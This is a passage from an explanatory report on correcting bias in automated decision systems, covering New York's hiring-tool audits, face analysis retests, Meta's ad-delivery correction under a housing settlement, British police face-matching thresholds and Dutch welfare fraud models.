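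The law also prompted discussion inside companies. Some auditors said their clients had begun to document their AI systems and that employees felt more entitled to a say in how the company used them. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers ask what a tool does and whether they need it.

This defence is partly reasonable, because a city cannot enforce an auditing law for long without competent auditors, and auditors need practice. But the auditing trade can grow without protecting job candidates. Two interviewees said that broader advisory work paid better than the audits, and one did not think it was an auditor's job to serve candidates as well as the client. The public data is also less useful than its size suggests, because employers decide whether to contribute to it.

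The researchers' proposals would reduce that discretion. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that reduces a candidate's data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and keep all audits in one public collection. Inspectors could then treat an unregistered tool as a violation, which would largely end null compliance.

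Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. The insurance company in the invented audit would have met a minimum of 0.8 by selecting six more Black applicants, so the requirement need not be hard to meet. But if employers could still exempt themselves, a minimum would give those with the worst ratios even more reason to say that the law did not apply to them.

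## Commercial systems tested before and after a correction

New York's published audits rarely show whether a tool has improved. Improvement is easier to detect when outsiders run the same test with and without a correction, as they have for face analysis software and for the system that decides who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram.

### Face analysis after a public audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament from several countries. About 45 per cent of the faces were women's, and 46 per cent had darker skin. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies that made the programs (Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++) in December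 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women each program misclassified. The 2017 figures come from Gizmodo Australia and The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

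| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

This was a real improvement. The companies had not received the test photographs, so they could not have trained their programs on them. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their programs less accurate for that group. However, IBM's program still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. The error rates also exclude photographs in which a program found no face, so they would not show whether a program often failed to detect dark-skinned people.

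It is less certain that the public naming caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos did about as badly overall in 2018 as the named companies had in 2017, which fits the idea that pressure led the named companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. IBM released its new version after only 66 days and may already have been working on it. Kairos had publicly discussed the audit and still lagged behind, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to fix it within a few months.

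Better accuracy does not determine how customers should use the software. A shop could use a perfectly accurate program to show men and women different prices, and police who use face matching need rules about whom they may search for as well as a low error rate. The retest did not track the companies' customers, so it is evidence that a measured disparity fell, but not that anyone was treated better.

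### How an ad finds its audience

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made a more complicated correction. An advertiser on these platforms first chooses who may see an ad, for example adults who live near a block of flats. These people are the *eligible audience*. The budget seldom covers all of them, so Meta's software decides which of them actually see the ad. Whenever someone is about to reach an advertising space, the ads that could fill it compete in an automatic auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

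total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to click on the ad, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $2 and, for simplicity, a quality score of zero. The model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a click from one person and a 1 per cent chance from another, so the ad is worth 4 cents in the first auction and 2 cents in the second. It beats a rival ad worth 3 cents in the first auction but loses to it in the second. If the people with low predictions are mostly Black, few Black people will see the landlord's ad, even though the landlord never mentioned race. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds that competition from other advertisers and differences in how much groups engage with ads can also skew delivery.

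Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to separate the platform's effect on who sees an ad from the advertiser's choices. They ran pairs of ads with neutral targeting and found that delivery was still skewed by gender and race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that later studies found skewed delivery of job and education ads that may break discrimination law.

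### Two settlements

ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by race, and in 2018 that some employers were showing job ads only to men. In March 2019 Facebook reached its first settlement, with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. The settlement mainly addressed how advertisers chose their audiences. Facebook agreed to limit the targeting options for housing ads. It also replaced Lookalike Audience, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The replacement, Special Ad Audience, was meant to find similar people without using details such as age, gender or postcode.

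Sapiezynski and colleagues tested both tools and found that the replacement was still biased. This was probably because people's other characteristics and online behaviour served as proxies for the details Facebook had removed. Even with the settlement's limits on targeting, the auction could still skew delivery within whatever audience the advertiser chose.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged disparate treatment and disparate impact, and this time it challenged the delivery algorithm as well as the targeting options and the look-alike tool. Meta denied liability but settled, paying $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. It stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and agreed to build a system to reduce differences in sex and in race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing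 ad and those who saw it. If the department had found the system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have continued.

### Measuring the gap

Meta launched its correction, the Variance Reduction System, for American housing ads in January 2023. *Variance* here is a measure of the gap between two audiences, unrelated to variance in statistics. It depends on *impressions*, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person.

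- A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the ad impressions, for any advertiser, that the eligible audience received over the previous 30 days.
- Its *delivery ratio* is its share of the impressions of this particular ad.

Variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the landlord's ad has these ratios:

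| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| White | 50% | 64% | 14 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 28, and the variance is half of that, 14 per cent. Meta would have to move 14 per cent of all impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible ratios.

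The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. If an audience contains 500 men who each saw 200 ads last month and 500 women who each saw 300, the women's eligible ratio is 60 per cent, although they are half the audience. Meta's own account of the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), defends using the eligible audience as the baseline. It argues that Meta already restricts how advertisers can target housing ads, and that the ranking algorithms have no influence on whom advertisers choose to target.

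### Changing the bids

The system narrows the gap by changing bids while an ad is running:

1. Meta counts the ad's impressions by group. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, using census statistics. It then adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.
2. When a user could see the ad, a model receives a list of numbers that summarises that user, along with the direction of the ad's current gap. Nobody tells the model the user's gender or race.
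3. The model decides whether to raise the bid for this user or leave it alone. In another version it can lower the bid.
4. The system multiplies the advertiser's bid accordingly, and the auction goes ahead as usual.
5. Meta periodically updates the counts with the new impressions, and the process repeats.

In the landlord's example, a multiplier of 1.6 would raise the ad's value for the second person from 2 to 3.2 cents, enough to beat the rival ad. Meta trained the model on past auctions by rewarding it when impressions went to a group that had received too few.

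The model can therefore succeed only if the summary of a user contains some information about gender and race. Proxies make this correction possible without race as an input, although they usually allow discrimination to persist after race is removed from a system's inputs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using gender and race directly. It is unclear how much legal protection Meta gets from using them indirectly if it is accused of disparate treatment.

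### The targets and the paid reviewer

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for how many housing ads had to have a variance of no more than 10 per cent, and how many no more than 5 per cent. The targets rose in stages until December 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm proposed and paid by Meta and accepted by the department, checked the results every four months. The figures below cover ads with more than 1,000 impressions and come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023, 2024).

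| Share of ads with | January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender variance up to 10% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender variance up to 5% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance up to 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race variance up to 5% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including the lower ones for early 2023. The system was already running in the first period, so the table can't show how large the gaps were beforehand. The two periods are also not quite comparable, because in 2023 Meta counted only ads that started and finished within the same four months. From 2024 it also counted ads that had started earlier, which may have given the system more time to work.

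A 10 per cent limit is looser than it sounds, particularly for small groups. If a group's eligible ratio is 10 per cent and nobody in it sees the ad, the variance can be exactly 10 per cent, and the ad counts towards the target.

For each ad, Guidehouse, the reviewer, received the totals for each group and the variance Meta had calculated. It applied the formula to these totals and got the same results as Meta on every measure. This check rules out a mistake in the final arithmetic but can't detect wrong totals, so Guidehouse also tested Meta's process on an invented set of users and ads. In the 2023 test, the privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent, which made Meta's results look worse, at least on that data.

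The reviewer did not see the advertisers' costs or individual users' records from the real ads, and it did not place test ads of its own. The settlement required Meta to hand over any information needed to verify compliance, and the court would settle disputes. But the agreed targets concerned only variance, so costs were outside the reviewer's task.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each of six ads twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. The researchers expected the hair product ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad to white men.

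The researchers targeted lists of registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta reports the region of people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers chose only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. A viewer's region then indicated their race. They tested each ad three times for gender and three times for race, which made 36 pairs. Each ad in a pair ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, so the comparison cost about $1,440.

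The system reduced the racial gap. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. Gender needed less correction, since variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

However, the corrected ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people reached rose by 12.02 per cent. These are largely the same loss, because reaching 9.82 per cent fewer people on a fixed budget would by itself raise the cost per person by about 11 per cent. An advertiser could probably make up the lost reach by spending more, but Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system has changed their bids.

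The researchers examined the hair product ad more closely, making three comparisons by race and three by gender. In four of the six, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on, so levelling down happened in practice. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure without a matching gain for the other. This is only one ad, and probably an unusually skewed one. It also shows that variance doesn't depend on which group is over-represented. The system reduced the number of Black people who saw this ad because they had been over-represented, and it would do the same with a housing ad that reached unusually many Black people.

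### Job and credit ads

Meta extended the system to American job and credit ads in October 2023, although the settlement did not require this. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair product ad again with job and credit labels. The audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black when the ad was labelled as housing, but 55 to 60 per cent Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, not much lower than the 60 to 65 per cent with no label. Variance stayed above 10 per cent.

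Meta had not promised to meet any target for these ads, and the test used only one ad with three audiences. Still, the large difference between the labels suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the technology. An employer who sees that Meta applies the same system to job ads could easily assume it works equally well there.

### What the targets allow

The targets are based on impressions, so Meta can meet them by showing an ad repeatedly to the same person. Imana and colleagues imagine an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each account for 100 of the 200 impressions, so if the eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero. But only one of the 101 people reached is a woman. If Meta calculated variance from people instead of impressions, it would be about 49 per cent. The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that Meta's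 system delivers ads this way.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether 1,000 or a million people see it. For race, 19 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions are allowed to exceed the 10 per cent limit. Imana and colleagues calculated how much this could matter, using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024 because Meta publishes data on those. The exempt 19 per cent would account for about 19 per cent of the ads' 1.3 billion impressions if they were chosen at random, but 78.9 per cent if they were the largest ads. In that case, the limit would apply to only about a fifth of impressions.

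This is a loophole in the settlement, but there is no evidence that Meta used it. Guidehouse's 2024 figures are weak evidence that it did not, since 85.5 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10 per cent limit for race, compared with 83.8 per cent of all ads with at least 300. Ads with more impressions give the system more feedback, so they should do better if Meta applied the system evenly. However, the figures don't separate the very largest ads, where selective use would matter most. Imana and colleagues would set separate targets for ads of different sizes.

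*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies, describes another gap in the system, which does not consider combinations of characteristics. Suppose half the eligible audience is Black and half is female. If only Black men and white women see the ad, in equal numbers, the variance is zero for both race and gender, yet no Black woman has seen it. The system also does nothing about disability or national origin, although the Fair Housing Act covers both.

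### How far to trust the outside test

None of the test ads was for housing, which is the most important limit. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers could not run one without the system. Instead, they labelled other ads as housing ads, including several they had chosen because they expected skewed delivery. The improvement and the extra cost may be larger or smaller for an ordinary rental ad.

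Imana and colleagues also did not know Meta's eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected ads, which gave 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white. This is partly circular, because the corrected ads will naturally be close to their own average. But a separate check gave a similar ratio. Meta had matched more of the white voters on the researchers' lists to real accounts, and the matched audience was about 43 per cent Black and 57 per cent white. If the hair product ad were measured against an even split instead, its variance would still be lower with the system, at 6 or 7 per cent compared with 10 to 15 per cent without it.

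Imana and colleagues showed the two ads in each pair to different people to keep the ads from competing with each other, so some differences may reflect competition from other advertisers. They also inferred race from region, so some apparent racial differences could be regional. Earlier studies checked for this by repeating each test with the regions swapped, but Imana and colleagues skipped this step to save money because it had made little difference before. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the racial gap narrowed so consistently.

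### A cheaper correction

Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with a much simpler method, which split a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with Meta's system, and at a lower cost per person. Meta could therefore probably have reduced the gap without losing so much reach.

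Housing advertisers could not easily split their budgets by race themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected characteristics. Meta would have to do it for them, using its estimates of race. That would be easier to explain than having a model adjust bids, but openly sorting people by race looks more like disparate treatment. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal impressions. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that better options exist, not as a finished solution.

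They also suggest requiring that a correction not reduce an ad's total impressions, or making Meta share the cost. Hardt and colleagues had argued that bearing the cost of a fairness correction gives a company an incentive to improve its model. Here the cost falls on advertisers, who cannot change the model, so Meta has less reason to look for a cheaper method.

Meta regards the system as a success. Timmaraju and colleagues report a significant improvement in the measure the company chose. Austin (2023), writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that approaches to fairness in advertising are still developing but that the company "cannot wait for consensus". This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect measure, but a weaker one for keeping it once outsiders have shown how much the correction can reduce reach.

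The system changed who saw the ads, but neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues tracked who contacted a landlord or signed a lease, so none of this evidence shows whether anyone found a better home.

### After June 2026

When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether the court extended the oversight, or whether Meta has kept the system running since that date. *Into the Unknown* described the system as in use in May 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest from October 2024. The department has since turned against disparate impact, one of the two legal theories behind its lawsuit, so it may have little interest in a new agreement.

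Meta introduced the system only in the United States and, for housing and job ads, in Canada. In October 2026 Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reported on a complaint from the Netherlands. The campaign group Global Witness had paid Facebook to run real job ads with neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation, pursued the case. Berty Bannor, a lawyer there, told the agency that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex.

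## Police face matching: a correction applied and reversed

British police corrected their face matching software in autumn 2024 and reversed the correction a month later. Unlike Meta, which kept its correction running while a settlement required it to meet fixed targets, the police had no target to meet. A national laboratory had measured the software's errors at several settings, and police documents record how the new setting affected ordinary searches.

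### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million *custody photos*, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests says that forces search these photos about 25,000 times a month. The Home Office is the interior ministry, which buys the software. The searches are *retrospective*, meaning that police run them after a crime, whereas *live* facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. A search works as follows:

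1. An officer submits a *probe image* of an unknown suspect, such as a still from CCTV.
2. The software compares the face with the custody photos and gives each photo a similarity score.
3. It discards photos that score below a threshold and lists the others as candidates, most similar first.
4. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye.
5. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

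Suppose police run four searches, and the highest-scoring photo in each is as follows:

| Probe image | Highest-scoring photo | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear phone picture | The suspect | 0.93 |
| Blurred CCTV still | The suspect | 0.78 |
| Picture of someone not in the database | A stranger | 0.82 |
| Picture of someone not in the database | A stranger | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.7, police get two suspects and two innocent strangers. Raising it to 0.8 removes one stranger but also the suspect in the blurred still. Raising it to 0.9 removes the other stranger and leaves one suspect. No threshold removes both strangers and keeps both suspects, because a poor picture of the right person can score lower than a good picture of the wrong one.

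### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the database's software, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 photos. With the volunteer's own photo in the collection and no threshold, the software ranked that photo first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed the volunteer's photo, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. The table gives the results as percentages of searches.

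| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right person found** | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| **Wrong person returned** | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
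| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman. At 0.70 it was only about five times as likely, but the lower threshold is still much worse for Black women, because it produces a wrong candidate in 72 per cent of searches instead of 10 per cent. The ratio of 100 is very imprecise, because the laboratory ran roughly 800 of these searches for white women, and their error rate of 0.1 per cent represents about one search. The gap between white people and the other two groups is still too large to be due to chance.

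A single threshold usually cannot equalise error rates between groups, but a high enough one can bring the rate of false matches close to zero for every group, which nearly closes the gap in that rate. A higher threshold also makes the software miss more suspects. At 0.90, it found the right person in 99 per cent of searches for Asian men, 90.5 per cent for white men and 83 per cent for Black men.

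The people at risk from a wrong match are those whose photos police already hold. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated each group's share of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that probe images had the same mix of people as its arrest figures. Asian men would be 7 per cent of the people searched for but 27 per cent of the wrong top candidates. The shares would be 1 and 9 per cent for Black women, and 69 and 29 per cent for white men.

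These rates do not carry over directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so it contains more lookalikes. Unlike the test collection, it also doesn't have equal numbers of each group. Most of the test pictures were much clearer than a typical CCTV still.

### A month at the higher threshold

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's tests. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that a 2021 upgrade produced seven times as many correct matches. Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

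Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. This significantly reduced the bias, according to NPCC documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed the change the following month.

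The public heard nothing for more than a year, until the Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. According to the accompanying summary, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The next day the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, and called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this".

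The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office's summary puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99 per cent "at the operational setting used by police". If that figure comes from the laboratory's table, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, the software wrongly returned someone in at least 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people, so the phrase "a limited set of circumstances" understates the problem.

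### What the lost leads were worth

How much the police lost when the rate fell from 56 to 14 per cent depends on how many of the lost candidates were the right person. Out of 1,000 searches, 560 returned a candidate before the change and 140 afterwards. If 150 of the 560 had found the right person, and 135 of the 140 did, the police lost 15 real leads and got rid of 405 false ones. If 500 of the 560 had been right, and all of the 140 were, the police lost 360 real leads. The NPCC's figures are consistent with both cases.

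The limited evidence points towards the first. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2 per cent. This total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and some successes may have gone unrecorded. However, the laboratory used clear pictures, on which a high threshold loses fewer correct matches than it would on blurred ones. The forces could have settled the question by checking how many of their earlier matches had led to a confirmed identification, and how many of those would have met the higher threshold.

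The police have a good case that the technology itself is useful. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifying a suspect took minutes instead of about 14 days. A later edition mentions an identification within 10 minutes and a man who admitted 79 burglaries. Police also use searches to identify missing or dead people. Without the software, detectives would rely more on witnesses and officers' memories, which are also fallible.

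But these successes justify the lower threshold only if the higher one would have missed them. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time. Police could also have varied the threshold by crime, keeping a low one for, say, murder and a higher one for shoplifting, with stricter checks whenever they used the low one.

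### Whether human checks protect people

The official reply is that people, not the software, decide whom to investigate. In its summary, the Home Office stresses that a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine each possible match and look for other evidence. It says these safeguards have always been in place. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance.

Checking by eye is hard because the software has picked the most similar faces from 19 million photos. The second officer looks at the same two pictures as the first, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Even a good check may leave the disparity in place. If operators reject nine out of ten wrong candidates in every group, far fewer people face a wrong match, but the ratio between groups stays the same. The laboratory did not test operators' checks, and the Home Office's summary gives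 no figure for how many wrong candidates operators reject.

Finding other evidence is a much stronger safeguard, if officers do it. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate, and the inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the main findings:

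- Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it.
- Some did not always make enough of these enquiries.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.
- Users submitted unsuitable probe images, including blurred ones and ones with several faces.
- The software was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

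These findings cast doubt on the claim that training and guidance protect the public from the bias, although they do not show that most officers skip the checks. The inspectorate was not hostile to the technology, since in 2025 it had encouraged forces to make full use of retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The inspectorate's figures also suggest that the police never went back to the higher threshold. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that UK police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match.

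Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, according to the NPCC documents. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out people whom police questioned and released. CaraComp notes that the inspectors found police did not always log their use of the software, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. The ICO found a similar weakness when it audited five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was worse for retrospective searches than for live ones, and that the regulator wanted clearer records and better checks for accuracy and bias.

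### Checks in American police forces

American police also describe a face match as a lead that needs checking, but checks have been missed there too. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports gaps in oversight of about 26,000 searches by New York police, about a third of which were unchecked. The unchecked searches did not necessarily produce wrong matches, so the figure does not measure the resulting harm.

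In 2024 police arrested a man at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state, after software reported a 93 per cent match. Prosecutors later dropped the case. A score like this measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person. Asking where the man had been on the day of the crime would have been a better test. CaraComp also reports on a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

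Detroit has gone furthest in turning such a case into a rule. Its police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter and a security contractor picked his photo from a line-up. The line-up was weak confirmation of the match, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the thief and a witness was likely to see it too. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. British guidance also requires other evidence, but Detroit's rule is more specific about what is not enough.

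### The replacement software

The Home Office's longer-term answer is a different program, made by Idemia. A separate Home Office report, *Summary* (2025), describes tests of the program and reports that it can search with high accuracy at settings where there is no significant variation between groups. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the program had "no statistically significant bias".

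The Idemia result is promising but weaker than it sounds. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software on the same set of volunteers' photographs, and some groups had only a few dozen people, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. At a setting of 0.85, the old software's false matches also did not vary significantly between groups. It returned a wrong person in 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and in none for white women, a variation the laboratory judged too small to test. Police forces did not want to use that setting because it returned so few candidates.

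It is unclear whether the new software has entered service. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected to start using the software that year, but in November the inspectors still described the algorithm as biased. Updating the old software might have reduced the bias sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says later versions are more accurate and much less biased, though it has an interest in saying so.

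The new software will not prevent another reversal. According to the Home Office's summary of the Idemia tests, the police decide on changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could stop the police from lowering a threshold to get more leads, provided that the police have to report the change and the error rates for each group.

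## Welfare fraud models: correction, failure and withdrawal

British police went back to a biased setting because the fairer one returned too few leads. Some Dutch cities have instead withdrawn models that chose which welfare cases to investigate. Amsterdam is the most useful example because it followed nearly all the usual advice, tested its model before and after a correction, and measured the bias of its caseworkers. The city was trying to avoid repeating a national scandal.

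### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model to find incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefit. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, so non-Dutch parents received higher scores. A civil servant had to review each flagged claim by hand but was not told why the score was high. The reviewer therefore lacked the information needed to judge the output, and the EDPS considers having that information a condition of effective review.

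The authority suspended flagged parents' benefits and demanded large repayments. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or custody of their children. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model influenced which parents came under suspicion, so deleting nationality from it might have spread the harm more evenly. That change would not have softened the harsh recovery rules, which determined how much the parents suffered.

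In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims. It expected several thousand, but 44,000 people received €30,000 or more. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. The finance ministry had accepted parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. According to the sources, the authority had sent many of these parents such a letter, and politicians kept officials from checking the records. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, at least €600 million went to people who did not meet the ministry's test. But a letter does not prove that the authority treated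 a parent fairly, so some of these people may still have suffered discrimination.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for their actual losses, which can be much larger than the standard payment. About 16,000 parents had no decision yet, and in mid-August officials were working on only 2,770 of their applications, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). The Raad van State (Council of State), the court that hears appeals against government decisions, has suspended penalty payments for late decisions on these applications until June 2027 because the penalties would not make officials work faster. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling one of the routes to compensation completes about 300 applications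 a month, but would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027.

Some of the harm is hard to repair with money. The government had promised to review the files of all affected children who were taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this is not going ahead for now. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim and also towards her children. Van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026) reports that the court found the state could have foreseen the harm to them.

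### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam began using a model in 2018 to estimate which welfare recipients might be committing fraud. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) explains that the consulting firm Accenture built the model from records of known fraud cases, using 315 variables that included language courses, neighbourhood and past relationships. When journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested it on different profiles, a non-Dutch mother struggling with money received one of the highest risk scores, especially if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The city told them that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have spotted the bias before using the model by examining the list of variables. This is plausible for obvious proxies such as language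 courses, although a list does not show how much weight a model gives each variable. They write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023, after the journalists' report, but their table gives the last year of service as 2021, so it is unclear how far the report caused the withdrawal.

### What Amsterdam built

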